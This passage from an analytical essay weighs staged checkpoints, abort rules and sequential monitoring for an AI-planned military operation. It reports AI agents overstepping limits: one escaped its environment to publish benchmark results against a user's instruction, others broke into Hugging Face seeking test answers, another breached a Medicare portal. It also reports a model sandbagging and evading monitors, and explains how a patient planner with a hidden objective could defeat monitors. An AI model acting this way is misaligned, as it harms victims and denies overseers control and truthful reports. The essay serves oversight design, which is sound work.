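With the earlier figures (a 10% credence, half of hidden objectives caught and one good plan in ten halted), the limit on c is (20 − 9 − 0.14A)/81. As before, this is about 14% if aborting loses nothing (A = 0) and 10% if A is 20. The limit falls to zero when A reaches about 79, and staging then can't beat executing at once even if it takes no time and gives up no surprise.

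A single average hides how much the abort cost rises during the operation. Let h be the commander's credence in a hidden objective at a particular checkpoint. If there are no further chances to stop, continuing is worth (1 − h)V − hL, while aborting is worth −A. The commander should therefore abort if

$$h > \frac{V+A}{V+L}$$

The table uses invented figures for the loss from aborting at each of the four checkpoints. The last column shows how strong the warning must be to raise the commander's credence from 10% to the threshold.

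| Checkpoint | Abort cost | Abort if credence is above | How many times likelier the warning must be if there is a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 2 | 20% | 2.3 |
| After stage 2 | 20 | 24% | 2.8 |
| After stage 3 | 50 | 30% | 3.9 |
| After stage 4 | 200 | 60% | 13.5 |

A warning that appears in half of plans with a hidden objective and a tenth of those without would raise the estimated probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 36%. That justifies an abort after any of the first three stages, but not after stage 4, when the minesweepers are in the lane. At that point the commander would be right to go ahead despite a more than one in three chance of a hidden objective. The warning would not change the decision after stage 4, so the coalition gains nothing by waiting for it.

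The coalition should therefore conduct its most thorough reviews early. If halts are spread evenly over the four checkpoints, the average abort cost is 68 and the limit on c is under 2%. If all halts come at the first two, the average is 11 and the limit is about 12%. However, a patient planner leaves reviewers the least to find in those early stages.

The planner also partly controls how damaging an abort would be, since it decides which forces become exposed and when. A system with a hidden objective could put ships in danger early so that any later alarm comes too late. An honest system that minimises the number of days might do the same, because overlapping the steps saves time. The staff could ask for a version of the plan in which withdrawal stays low-risk for longer and see how much worse it does in simulation. If it takes eleven days instead of nine, the coalition might well accept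 it. A careless estimate of the damage from aborting can be deadly, as it was in 1980, when eight Americans died during the withdrawal from Eagle Claw, the cancelled attempt to rescue hostages in Iran.

### Measuring reversibility in AI systems

AI researchers have tried for years to make systems account for whether their actions can be undone. In work that began in 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalised an agent for actions that reduced the range of situations it could still reach. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a system to learn which of two situations usually comes first. If vases are often seen to break but never to become whole again, breaking one is probably irreversible. Such a system needs many examples to learn from, and military operations such as opening a strait are too rare to provide them.

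Recent work is mostly about language models that book flights, edit files or send messages, where people can write down in advance how to undo each action. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) divide actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that have an exact inverse, those that allow only compensation (such as cancelling a ticket for a fee), and those that allow neither. They conclude that better planning cannot remove the cost of reversing an action in the last two classes once an agent has taken it. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is a useful warning to anyone who expects a more capable planner to be able to undo such actions.

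Zhai and colleagues also tested what an agent should do when its user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Their method goes back to just before the first costly or irreversible step that conflicts with the new instructions and replans from there. In 1,008 runs, this worked about as well as starting again and wasted roughly one-fifteenth as much work. However, the tools were simulated, and the researchers had already labelled each one. A commander who suspected the frigate move would not know which steps conflicted with the coalition's purpose, or therefore how far back to go.

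They also recommend leaving irreversible steps until late. The strait plan does this, so it can be aborted early with little loss. But it also concentrates the possible harm in the last stage, where a patient planner intending harm would want it.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that blocks actions an agent could not reliably reverse. The system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action and scores each step from 0 to 1 using handwritten relations. It refuses the action if the lowest score is below 0.8 or if there is no such sequence. Performance improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task, and the stronger models often did worse. Kang and colleagues stress that task performance does not measure how much harm the system prevented, and that finding a sequence does not prove that recovery will succeed. A rule this strict would also forbid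 stage 5 of the strait plan, regardless of who wrote the plan.

Few systems can undo their effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of memory in AI agents, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to undo outside effects such as payments were rarer still. *Parallax (2026)* describes a design that saves a copy of a file or database before changing it, but acknowledges that this can't recall a sent email.

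Restoring a saved copy can also cause harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then made a legitimate change to it. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. Something similar could happen at the strait if an ally moved its ships forward under the protection of the newly arrived aircraft. Sending the aircraft home would restore the coalition's original position but leave the ally's ships unprotected.

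### Labelling the steps of an opaque plan

Even with ordinary software, people find it hard to agree on what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. When one of them re-rated a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 of the other 73 were more cautious. He was not an independent reviewer, so the comparison does not measure accuracy. But some of the differences came from questions a military staff would also face, such as whether to count what outsiders might observe.

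Their rules treat a message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible. If outsiders are notified only as a side effect of a change, the label depends on whether someone can reverse the change. Under this rule, the label for moving aircraft in stage 2 would depend on whether the aircraft can return, and the enemy's knowledge of the move would not count. A staff would have to change this rule before using the scheme.

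A step may also matter only in combination with another, which is a harder problem and one that irreversibility budgets share. Suppose the relay station carries the line that the hostile government and a neighbour use to settle incidents at sea, and the frigates have been guarding the neighbour's port. Moving the frigates in stage 2 looks easy to reverse. But once the strike in stage 5 has cut the line, a minor clash near the unguarded port could grow into a second war before the ships return. The right label for stage 2 therefore depends on stage 5. Taking the lowest score among the steps would also miss this dependence.

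Software can catch a dangerous combination of steps if someone has described it beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi's system treats sending data out as irreversible once an agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. When they replayed recorded attacks, their rule would have paused all 29 in which they could identify the harmful action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing. It added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. All of the improvement came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. The designers knew that data escapes when an agent reads it and then sends it out, but nobody on the coalition's staff knows which pair of steps in the strait plan to look for.

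The planner may be the only source of that information, and its account is unreliable. If it has a hidden objective, it has a reason to describe the frigate move as harmless. Even if it is honest, it may have found the combination by trial and error in simulation and be unable to explain it.

Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any action it does not recognise as irreversible. The staff could do the same with every step they cannot explain, and require the same authority for moving the frigates as for firing a missile. They might also make the move safer without understanding it, by sending other escorts to the port before the frigates leave. The frigates would still be available if the plan needs them, but their departure would no longer leave the port empty, if that was its purpose. This precaution works only for dangers the staff can think of, and others may be harder to foresee than an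 empty port.

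## What a monitor can notice between stages

The coalition's staff can watch for actions that were not in the plan, even though it cannot set a tripwire for a danger nobody has thought of. To spot those actions, it needs a written baseline. Before each stage, officers would record which units should move, what they will use, whom they will contact and what the planning system predicts. At the checkpoint, they would compare that record with what happened.

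### What a tripwire can watch

A monitor can most easily notice departures from the declared plan. If the plan sends tankers to two bases and a later request from the system adds a third, an officer can spot the change without knowing why the plan works. Good planners also change their plans when the enemy does something new, so the request is suspicious mainly if nothing in the enemy's behaviour explains it.

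The staff can also check whether the system uses resources it did not request. It might obtain satellite images of a coast far from the strait, or use ten times the computing power that planning around a minefield should need. The people who run the satellites and computers should log this use, because a log that the system keeps about itself is no more reliable than its other statements.

Contacts outside the operation, such as a query to another command's personnel records or a message to a shipping contractor, should be rarer. Suppose they occur in 1% of honest plans and 10% of plans with a hidden objective. One such contact would raise the commander's credence in a hidden objective from 10% to about 53%, but this check would miss nine in ten plans with a hidden objective.

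Comparing results with forecasts takes more preparation, since one forecast proves little. Before stage 1, the staff could ask the system for fifty small forecasts, such as whether a particular radar will switch on when a drone passes. If the system gives each an 80% chance and the events are independent, about 40 should come true. If only 30 do, the system probably has a bad model of the enemy. This check mostly catches mistakes, because a planner with a hidden objective needs an accurate picture of the enemy as much as an honest planner does.

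A stage's success is weak evidence of the planner's purpose for the same reason. Suppose a stage succeeds 90% of the time under an honest planner and 85% under one that also has a hidden objective. Five successes in a row would lower a monitor's estimate of the probability of a hidden objective only from 10% to about 8%.

### Harm that shows only in the sequence

Suppose that in each stage the system requests one more surveillance flight along a neutral neighbour's coast. Each flight is cheap and has a sensible reason, and reviewers approve it at each checkpoint. After four stages the coalition has mapped the neighbour's air defences, which nobody would have approved if the system had requested it all at once.

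*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took steps that each looked acceptable but added up to outcomes that nobody would have approved. It could also persist in following one instruction when another conflicted with it. In one case, the user had told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's rules called for publishing them, and the model got out of its closed environment to do so.

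OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can halt a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, though the company gives no figures and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

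A similar monitor would probably catch the flights along the neutral coast. It would help less with the frigates, because OpenAI's monitor could compare the model's actions with what the user wanted, and here the commander approved the frigate move as part of the plan. If there are too many orders for people to read, the staff could use *trusted monitoring*, in which a weaker, trusted AI system watches the actions of the stronger, untrusted one.

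### Wald's test

Some harm can be detected only by counting cases. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered patients for years, but the death of any one elderly patient was rarely surprising. Spiegelhalter and colleagues later showed that a running test of medical outcomes could have helped to identify him much earlier, according to *Sequential probability ratio test*, a reference article on the method.

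The statistician Abraham Wald developed this test during the Second World War to make industrial quality control more efficient. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives the theory. The same text was a report for the US government's wartime research office, and its library record is marked "No longer restricted". A companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945), describes the rule in plain terms. An investigator first decides what risk of each kind of mistake is acceptable, then collects cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose between two courses of action.

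For a staged plan, the staff would keep a running product

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid H)}{P(x_i \mid \text{not } H)}$$

where H again means that the plan has a hidden objective and xᵢ is what the monitor recorded in stage i, either an alarm or nothing. Each factor is the probability of that record if there is a hidden objective, divided by its probability if there is none. In the letters of the expected-value formula, the staff wants to catch a share d of hidden objectives and halt a share f of honest plans. Wald's boundaries are then approximately

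$$\text{halt if } \Lambda_n \ge \frac{d}{f}, \qquad \text{clear the plan if } \Lambda_n \le \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

and between the two the staff carries on and keeps watching.

Suppose that alarms occur in 10% of stages under an honest plan and in 30% under a hidden objective, and that the stages are independent. An alarm multiplies the product of the likelihood ratios by 0.3/0.1, or 3. A quiet stage multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the staff wants to catch 90% of hidden objectives and halt only 10% of honest plans, it halts the plan when the product reaches 9 and clears the plan when the product falls to one ninth. Alarms in the first two stages are enough to halt the plan, but clearing it takes at least nine quiet stages.

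The strait plan has only five stages, and a test with a fixed number of stages would need 25 to achieve those error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential test needs the fewest observations on average among tests with equal error rates, but with these alarm rates it would still need more than ten. The staff could get more observations by checking every day or every order instead of every stage, though this helps only to the extent that the checks are independent. For example, if ten officers look at the same tanker movement, their checks count as one observation.

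### Waiting for a second alarm

The commander will therefore have to decide before the test is finished, using whatever evidence there is. The table shows how five monitored stages would change a starting credence of 10%.

| Alarms in five stages | Chance under an honest plan | Chance under a hidden objective | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 17% | 3% |
| One | 33% | 36% | 11% |
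| Two | 7% | 31% | 32% |
| Three or more | 1% | 16% | 68% |

A cautious commander might want to abort at the first alarm. The next table compares that rule with rules that wait for more alarms. Success is again worth 100, and a hidden objective loses 400. The table assumes that all five checks come before the plan can do any harm, that aborting carries no penalty, and that staging the plan does not reduce surprise.

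| Rule | Hidden plans stopped | Honest plans stopped | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute at once | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| Abort at the first alarm | 83% | 41% | 46 |
| Abort at the second alarm | 47% | 8% | 61.5 |
| Abort at the third alarm | 16% | 1% | 56 |

Aborting at the first alarm stops most plans with a hidden objective, but it also aborts two in five honest plans, which makes it worse than having no monitor. Waiting for a second alarm works much better, even though it lets through more than half of the plans with a hidden objective.

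After an alarm in stage 1, the commander can still run the next stage before deciding, as long as that stage can do no harm. The alarm raises the credence to 25%, and with these stakes the commander should refuse any plan above 20% if the decision has to be made immediately. But if the remaining four stages are quiet, the credence falls back to 11% and the plan is worth carrying out.

The result depends on the assumptions, most of which favor the monitor. The strait plan has four stages before its strike, so an alarm in stage 5 comes too late. With only four useful checks, the two-alarm rule is worth about 59, compared with 61.5 for five. If each halt loses 50 units, the five-check value of the two-alarm rule falls to about 55.5. The value of aborting at the first alarm falls to about 24, because that rule halts nearly half of all operations. If staging uses up more than about 14% of the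 plan's value, executing at once is better than the two-alarm rule even when halts lose nothing.

Alarms may also have a common cause. An honest planner that has misread one habit of the enemy's radar crews could set off the same alarm in every stage. In the extreme case, where a plan either triggers the alarm every time or never does, the commander learns no more from five stages than from one. The best rule is then worth 53, and five quiet stages lower the credence only to about 8%.

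The test also assumes that a planner's alarm rate stays the same. If a planner starts pursuing its hidden objective only in stage 4, its quiet early stages count in its favour, and an alarm after three quiet stages leaves the credence at about 14%. In 1954 E. S. Page published a method for detecting a change partway through a process. Applied here, his method would keep the running product from falling below its starting value, so an alarm in stage 4 would count as much as one in stage 1. But if the boundary for halting stayed the same, the staff would also halt more honest plans.

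Neither version works against a patient planner that keeps its alarm rate at 10%. Every factor in the product is then 1, so the credence stays at 10% whatever the monitor records. The two-alarm rule still halts 8% of plans, but the halted plans are now a random selection, and the rule's value drops to about 46. A commander who thinks half of the planners with hidden objectives are this careful should value the rule at about 54. If more than about three quarters are, executing the plan at once or refusing it is better than relying on the monitor.

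### How long detection took in 2026

An alarm also has to arrive in time. In two incidents at OpenAI, the alarm came late even though the agents involved made little effort to hide from people.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives the dates of the alarms.

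| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The people in charge of incident response still did not grasp its significance in early July |
| 27 June | An alert about activity inside the research network | Staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after a shared service failed, then signs that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
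| 11–13 July | No alert in OpenAI's account | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert about agents in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated |
| 20 July | Evidence linking its agents to the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containment |

OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to one of its models nine days after it began, the full length of the strait plan. The agents had gone from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrative access across several in less than 13 hours. They performed tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

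Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find out who was responsible, but it concerned activity that had played no part in the attack.

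The earlier alerts suggest that detection was only part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The tests also ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, including a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined. That is encouraging, but choosing the right monitor is easier once the attack is known.

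The other incident took much longer to discover. Early on 19 June Canberra time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health system, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, nearly eight weeks after the break-in. OpenAI had begun the review partly because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, so the Medicare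 breach might otherwise have stayed hidden for longer.

People then passed the news on slowly. Information Age reports that OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, almost a month after its own discovery. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it nearly 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. OpenAI and the government say they have no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

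Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and the record omits undiscovered incidents. The comparison with the strait is also unfair in one respect, because OpenAI was searching through billions of runs, while the coalition would be watching a single plan. OpenAI has also become faster. According to Infobae, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests. He said this had let it warn New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. In November the Australian government said it would make reporting such incidents compulsory.

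Even 48 hours is a long time in a nine-day operation with five stages. If every alarm reaches the commander one stage late, only three of the strait plan's alarms can arrive before the strike, and the value of the two-alarm rule falls from about 59 to 56. A two-stage delay lowers it to under 53. A delay like either of those in 2026 would leave the commander with almost no warning before the strike.

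### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text as well as the actions. The text could be a commander's most direct evidence of a plan's purpose. If the planner wrote that moving the frigates would leave the port empty, the staff would not have to work that out themselves.

This evidence is getting worse in at least one important case. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks, without the monitors noticing. The model's system card describes a "substantial decrease",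 as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what the model can do but are weak evidence of what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved overall, with about half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. This is probably good news, but Astra is also harder to read, so the number of flags could have fallen because it misbehaved less or because more of its misconduct went undetected.

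In Wald's test, weaker monitoring brings the alarm rate for plans with a hidden objective closer to the rate for honest plans. If the hidden-objective rate falls from 30% to 20%, five stages without an alarm lower the credence that the plan has a hidden objective to about 6% instead of 3%, and the two-alarm rule is worth about 53 instead of 61.5. So a monitor that still raises at least one alarm in most plans with a hidden objective can lose more than 70% of its advantage over executing at once.

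### When the enemy supplies the signals

OpenAI could reconstruct both incidents from records that nobody outside the company was trying to falsify. But the coalition will read signals from a strait where the enemy jams radios, sets out decoys and moves its batteries at night. If results differ from the forecast, the plan may be bad, it may have another purpose, or the enemy may have deceived the coalition's sensors.

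The enemy can also set off alarms deliberately. If it can trigger an alarm in 10% of stages, whatever the kind of plan, the alarm rate rises to 19% for honest plans and 37% for those with a hidden objective. With five checks, the two-alarm rule is then worth less than 53. A staff that knows about the interference can bring the value back up to about 56 by waiting for a third alarm. Otherwise, it will halt almost a quarter of its honest plans without learning why there were so many alarms.

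The enemy may find it just as useful to suppress a signal. If it wants the frigates to leave port, it can react to the first two stages exactly as the plan predicted, and the staff will record the forecasts as successful.

The planning system can also affect the signals. Annett and Giordano warn that commanders may come to see an operation's results through the same data systems that shaped the decision, and so infer outcomes instead of observing them. They add that in contested settings the data may be incomplete, late or influenced by the system itself. If the strait planner also processes the drone footage from stage 1, it produces both the forecasts and the evidence used to check them. A mistake in how it recognises batteries would then appear in both, and comparing them would show no gap.

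The coalition should therefore take some of its signals from people and sensors that have no connection with the planner. In the attack on Hugging Face, the victim raised the alarm before OpenAI did. The enemy at the strait will not warn the coalition, but others might. A harbourmaster at the port the frigates left, or the captains of the merchant ships they had been guarding, could report unfamiliar vessels without knowing about the plan.

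## Whether commanders stop when the abort rule tells them to

Even if a harbourmaster's warning arrives in time and meets a tripwire's condition, the operation continues until someone orders it to stop. By then the commander may have spent weeks preparing and told several governments that all is going well. An American force in Iran obeyed its abort rule in 1980, but doing so led to deaths.

### Six helicopters

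Operation Eagle Claw was an attempt to rescue the Americans held hostage in Tehran since November 1979. Eight helicopters were to fly nearly 600 nautical miles by night from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to a desert site code-named Desert One, where they would refuel from transport aircraft and pick up the rescue force. The task force commander had concluded beforehand that the mission could go on only if at least six working helicopters reached the site. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation*, this minimum was "recorded in the plan".

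The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) is the public version of a review of the operation by six senior officers led by Admiral James Holloway. About two hours after take-off on 24 April, one crew landed and abandoned its helicopter because of a warning that a rotor blade was about to fail. A second pilot lost several instruments in a huge cloud of dust and turned back. A third helicopter reached Desert One with a hydraulic fault that nobody could repair in time, which left five working helicopters. According to the State Department's *After Action Report*, the task force commander received the news by radio and told Washington that he intended to abort. President Carter agreed.

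The deaths came during the withdrawal, when a helicopter moving aside so that another could refuel hit a transport aircraft carrying members of the rescue force. Eight crew members died and five other people were injured. Exploding ammunition then damaged several more helicopters, and the survivors left in the remaining transports.

The force obeyed the rule, but it is hard to say how much the rule influenced the decision. In mid-January the planners had required six helicopters at the refuelling stop and only five at the next one, so the sixth was a spare, and a determined commander could have argued for going on without it. But the rescue force grew over the following months, and by April five helicopters may have been too few to carry it. People obey a rule more readily when breaking it is physically impractical. A coalition that has to halt the strait plan on suspicion will usually have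 enough ships and aircraft to continue, so it may find its rule harder to obey.

The same operation had a second abort rule that worked less well. The crews were navigating by sight with night-vision goggles, and the mission was supposed to stop if they met weather they could not safely cross that way. Nobody had defined how poor the visibility had to be. When the lead helicopter met the dust, its pilot landed and called the task force commander, who asked whether the mission could continue. The pilot thought it could, and the commander told him to go on. The helicopters flew in these conditions for about two hours, and the last arrived 85 minutes late. The review noted the crews' reluctance to abort and said it would have set firm limits for weather and lateness. It also warned that very strict limits could reduce the initiative such a mission needs.

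The numerical rule stopped the mission, while the rule that depended on the word "safely" led to a discussion about whether to continue. One night is limited evidence, but it suggests writing "halt if more than four batteries move" instead of "halt if the enemy disperses significantly".

Rules can also stop a force for poor reasons. The pilot who turned back in the dust was minutes from clear air, and said later that he would have continued if he had known conditions were better at Desert One. Radio silence kept him from finding out. With one more working helicopter, the force would have met the minimum, though the reviewers thought the delay might still have put the next phase at risk and led to something worse.

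The review criticised the operation for lacking a full-scale rehearsal. At the strait, the coalition's staff could practise withdrawing the minesweepers from a half-cleared lane before stage 4 begins. Practice would make an abort less damaging, and a commander who has seen the withdrawal work would probably be less reluctant to order it.

### A strike called off without a rule

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump prepared to strike three Iranian targets in return. He said he asked how many people would die, and a general told him 150. Fortune (2019) quotes him as saying that he did not think this was proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. By his account, he stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due.

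Accounts differ on how far the operation had gone. DW reports that Trump told NBC he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air.

 

WABE's *Trump Says Strike On Iran Was ‘Cocked And Loaded’* cites a New York Times report that planes were already in the air and ships were in position. If Trump's version is right, he withheld approval at the last checkpoint rather than aborting a strike under way. Either way, no missiles had been fired, so stopping had much less serious consequences than it had at Desert One.

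None of these accounts mentions a rule set in advance to stop the strike if expected deaths reached a certain number. Trump stopped because of the casualty estimate, which anyone could understand. The case shows that a leader can stop late and without a rule, but that stopping then depends heavily on someone asking the right question. A checkpoint requiring the estimate earlier would have kept it from being left to the last minutes.

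### Experiments on persisting

Psychologists call it *escalation of commitment* when people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In the experiment that began this research, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a manager at a struggling company. Some chose which of two product lines would get extra money, while others learned that someone else had chosen. They then saw how both lines had performed over five years and divided another $20 million between them. Students gave far more to a failing line if they had picked it themselves.

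Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers, who invested more in the more promising product. The replication did not ask participants to briefly justify their first choice, as Staw's students had. That could matter here, because commanders justify their plans repeatedly in briefings and orders. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. The effect may well be real, but these results do not show that it is large or dependable, and none comes from officers commanding an operation.

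A commander may also persist for reasons other than self-deception. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found that people trust decision makers who escalate their commitment. A coalition commander who needs allies' confidence could reasonably worry about looking irresolute.

### Fixing the rule, or changing who decides

None of these experiments tested a stopping rule set in advance, so the case for one rests mostly on examples such as the six-helicopter minimum. Staff may also learn to ignore a tripwire that often fires on harmless plans in exercises.

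Staging quickly loses value when commanders ignore alarms. With the detection and false-alarm rates given earlier, staging is better than executing the plan all at once as long as it uses up less than about 14% of the plan's value. If the commander obeys only half of the alarms, and is no better than chance at picking the real ones, that limit falls to about 6%.

The coalition could instead give the abort decision to someone who did not approve the plan. Dunegan's field test in a working organisation gave conditional support to separating the first decision from later ones. But Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that reinvestment depended on whether people favoured the original choice. Those who favoured it but had not made it reinvested about as much as those who had. A deputy who was impressed by the plan after the same briefings would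 therefore add little. An officer who preferred the coalition's own six-week plan would be a better choice.

Such an officer might also stop too readily. If that doubled the false-alarm rate, the limit would again fall below 3%, a worse result than leaving the decision with a commander who ignores half the alarms. The officer should therefore have the power to apply the written rule, but no general power to cancel a plan they dislike.

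Holding people accountable for their decisions is another proposed remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the best-known study of such techniques, and that attempt failed.

### Deference to the system's advice

The planning system may advise the commander to continue, and the commander may follow that advice despite warnings or evidence against it, a tendency called *automation bias*. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an example from a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team on a staff course asked an AI tool, built on the language model GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this after thirty minutes, yet one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was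 slow to adjust and nearly lost.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and another of their exercises suggests the opposite. Earlier that month, student strategists proposed a far less aggressive response to a Chinese cyberattack than the AI had first recommended.

Fear of blame can also lead commanders to defer to the system. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that an operator who wrongly overrides a system takes the blame personally, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the system. The problem would be worse with the strait plan. If the commander aborted it, nobody would ever learn whether it would have worked, so the commander could not prove that the abort had prevented a disaster.

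Deferring to a computer is sometimes right. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer does better without them. But the Navy has observed a great many launches, and there is no comparable record for the strait planner.

Participants in the Carnegie Endowment exercise that Hill and Blair cite hesitated over an AI system's advice instead of deferring to it. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, presented a group with an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a hypothetical AI assistant that could recommend military action. The participants immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and they weighed its advice against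 that of the people in the room. They were technology and regional experts in a workshop, although Hill and Blair describe them as leaders.

The two findings may be compatible. The Carnegie group was new to the system and deciding whether to begin. Chivvis and Kavanagh themselves warn that people could feel strong pressure to go along with an AI when time is short and they have great confidence in it. One participant compared the system to having Henry Kissinger at the table. After four successful stages, with minesweepers within range of the enemy's guns, the strait commander would be short of time and confident in the AI. None of this evidence measures how often an officer would break an abort rule on an AI's advice.

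### Why an opaque plan is harder to stop

Everyone at Desert One knew what the helicopters were for, so they could see what losing three of them meant. Suppose instead that an AI plan's tripwire allows four batteries to move before stage 4, and five move. The planning system reports that some movement was expected, that batteries on the road are easier to hit, and that the strike should go ahead. This could be true, but the staff does not understand the plan well enough to check whether the strike depends on the batteries staying put, so it cannot tell an expected setback from a failure.

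The abort rule is also easy to argue away, because the staff will struggle to justify the limit it set. The planners of Eagle Claw could explain why they needed six helicopters, but nobody at the strait can say why the limit is four batteries and not five, because nobody knows how much movement the plan can tolerate.

A plausible explanation can change the decision without being very convincing. After the earlier warning, the credence in a hidden objective was about 36%, well above the 24% that justifies an abort after stage 2. If the commander thinks an honest system is twice as likely as a dishonest one to offer the explanation, the credence falls to about 22% and the plan continues. But a capable system with a hidden objective could offer the same explanation just as easily, in which case the explanation is not evidence and the credence should stay at 36%.

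The coalition can partly protect itself by having the system list, along with its forecasts for each stage, the setbacks it expects and the results that would mean the plan had failed. The staff would use that list to set the tripwires, and would not accept a new excuse after a tripwire had fired. This will stop some good plans, because even an honest system will sometimes fail to foresee a harmless setback. A dishonest system could list so many setbacks that almost nothing would count as failure, so the staff should limit the length of the list and ignore vague entries.

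## What staging costs in surprise, coherence and commitment

The coalition's reviews reduce the plan's value even if no tripwire ever fires. The enemy gets time to recover from surprise, parts of the plan may stop fitting together, and an enemy who knows the coalition might stop has a reason to hold out. In the expected-value formula, all three losses are part of c, the share of the plan's value lost to staging. Most of the evidence about the size of c concerns surprise.

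### What surprise is worth in battle

The best-known figures for the value of surprise come from Trevor Dupuy, an American officer and historian who studied past battles to work out what decides them. He held that surprise severely degrades a force's ability to fight, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017). His models therefore multiply the combat power of the side that achieves it. The Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016) puts the net multiplier at about 2.24 for complete surprise and 1.10 for minor surprise. The effect lasts three days and shrinks by a third each day.

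Dupuy set these multipliers by judgement, based on the gap between what happened in the battles he studied and what his models predicted, and he never validated them against his data. The gap would also reflect luck, leadership and anything else the models left out, so the multipliers may include effects that surprise didn't cause.

Chris Lawrence, the institute's president, later ran tests on larger databases and described them in his 2017 book *War by Numbers*. Woodford writes in *Dupuy's Verities* that the tests confirmed that surprise adds combat power beyond what better information provides. They also suggested that the main benefit of better information is avoiding surprise, which would partly offset the time a coalition spends on surveillance and review. Woodford calls the results tentative and says nobody has funded a follow-up.

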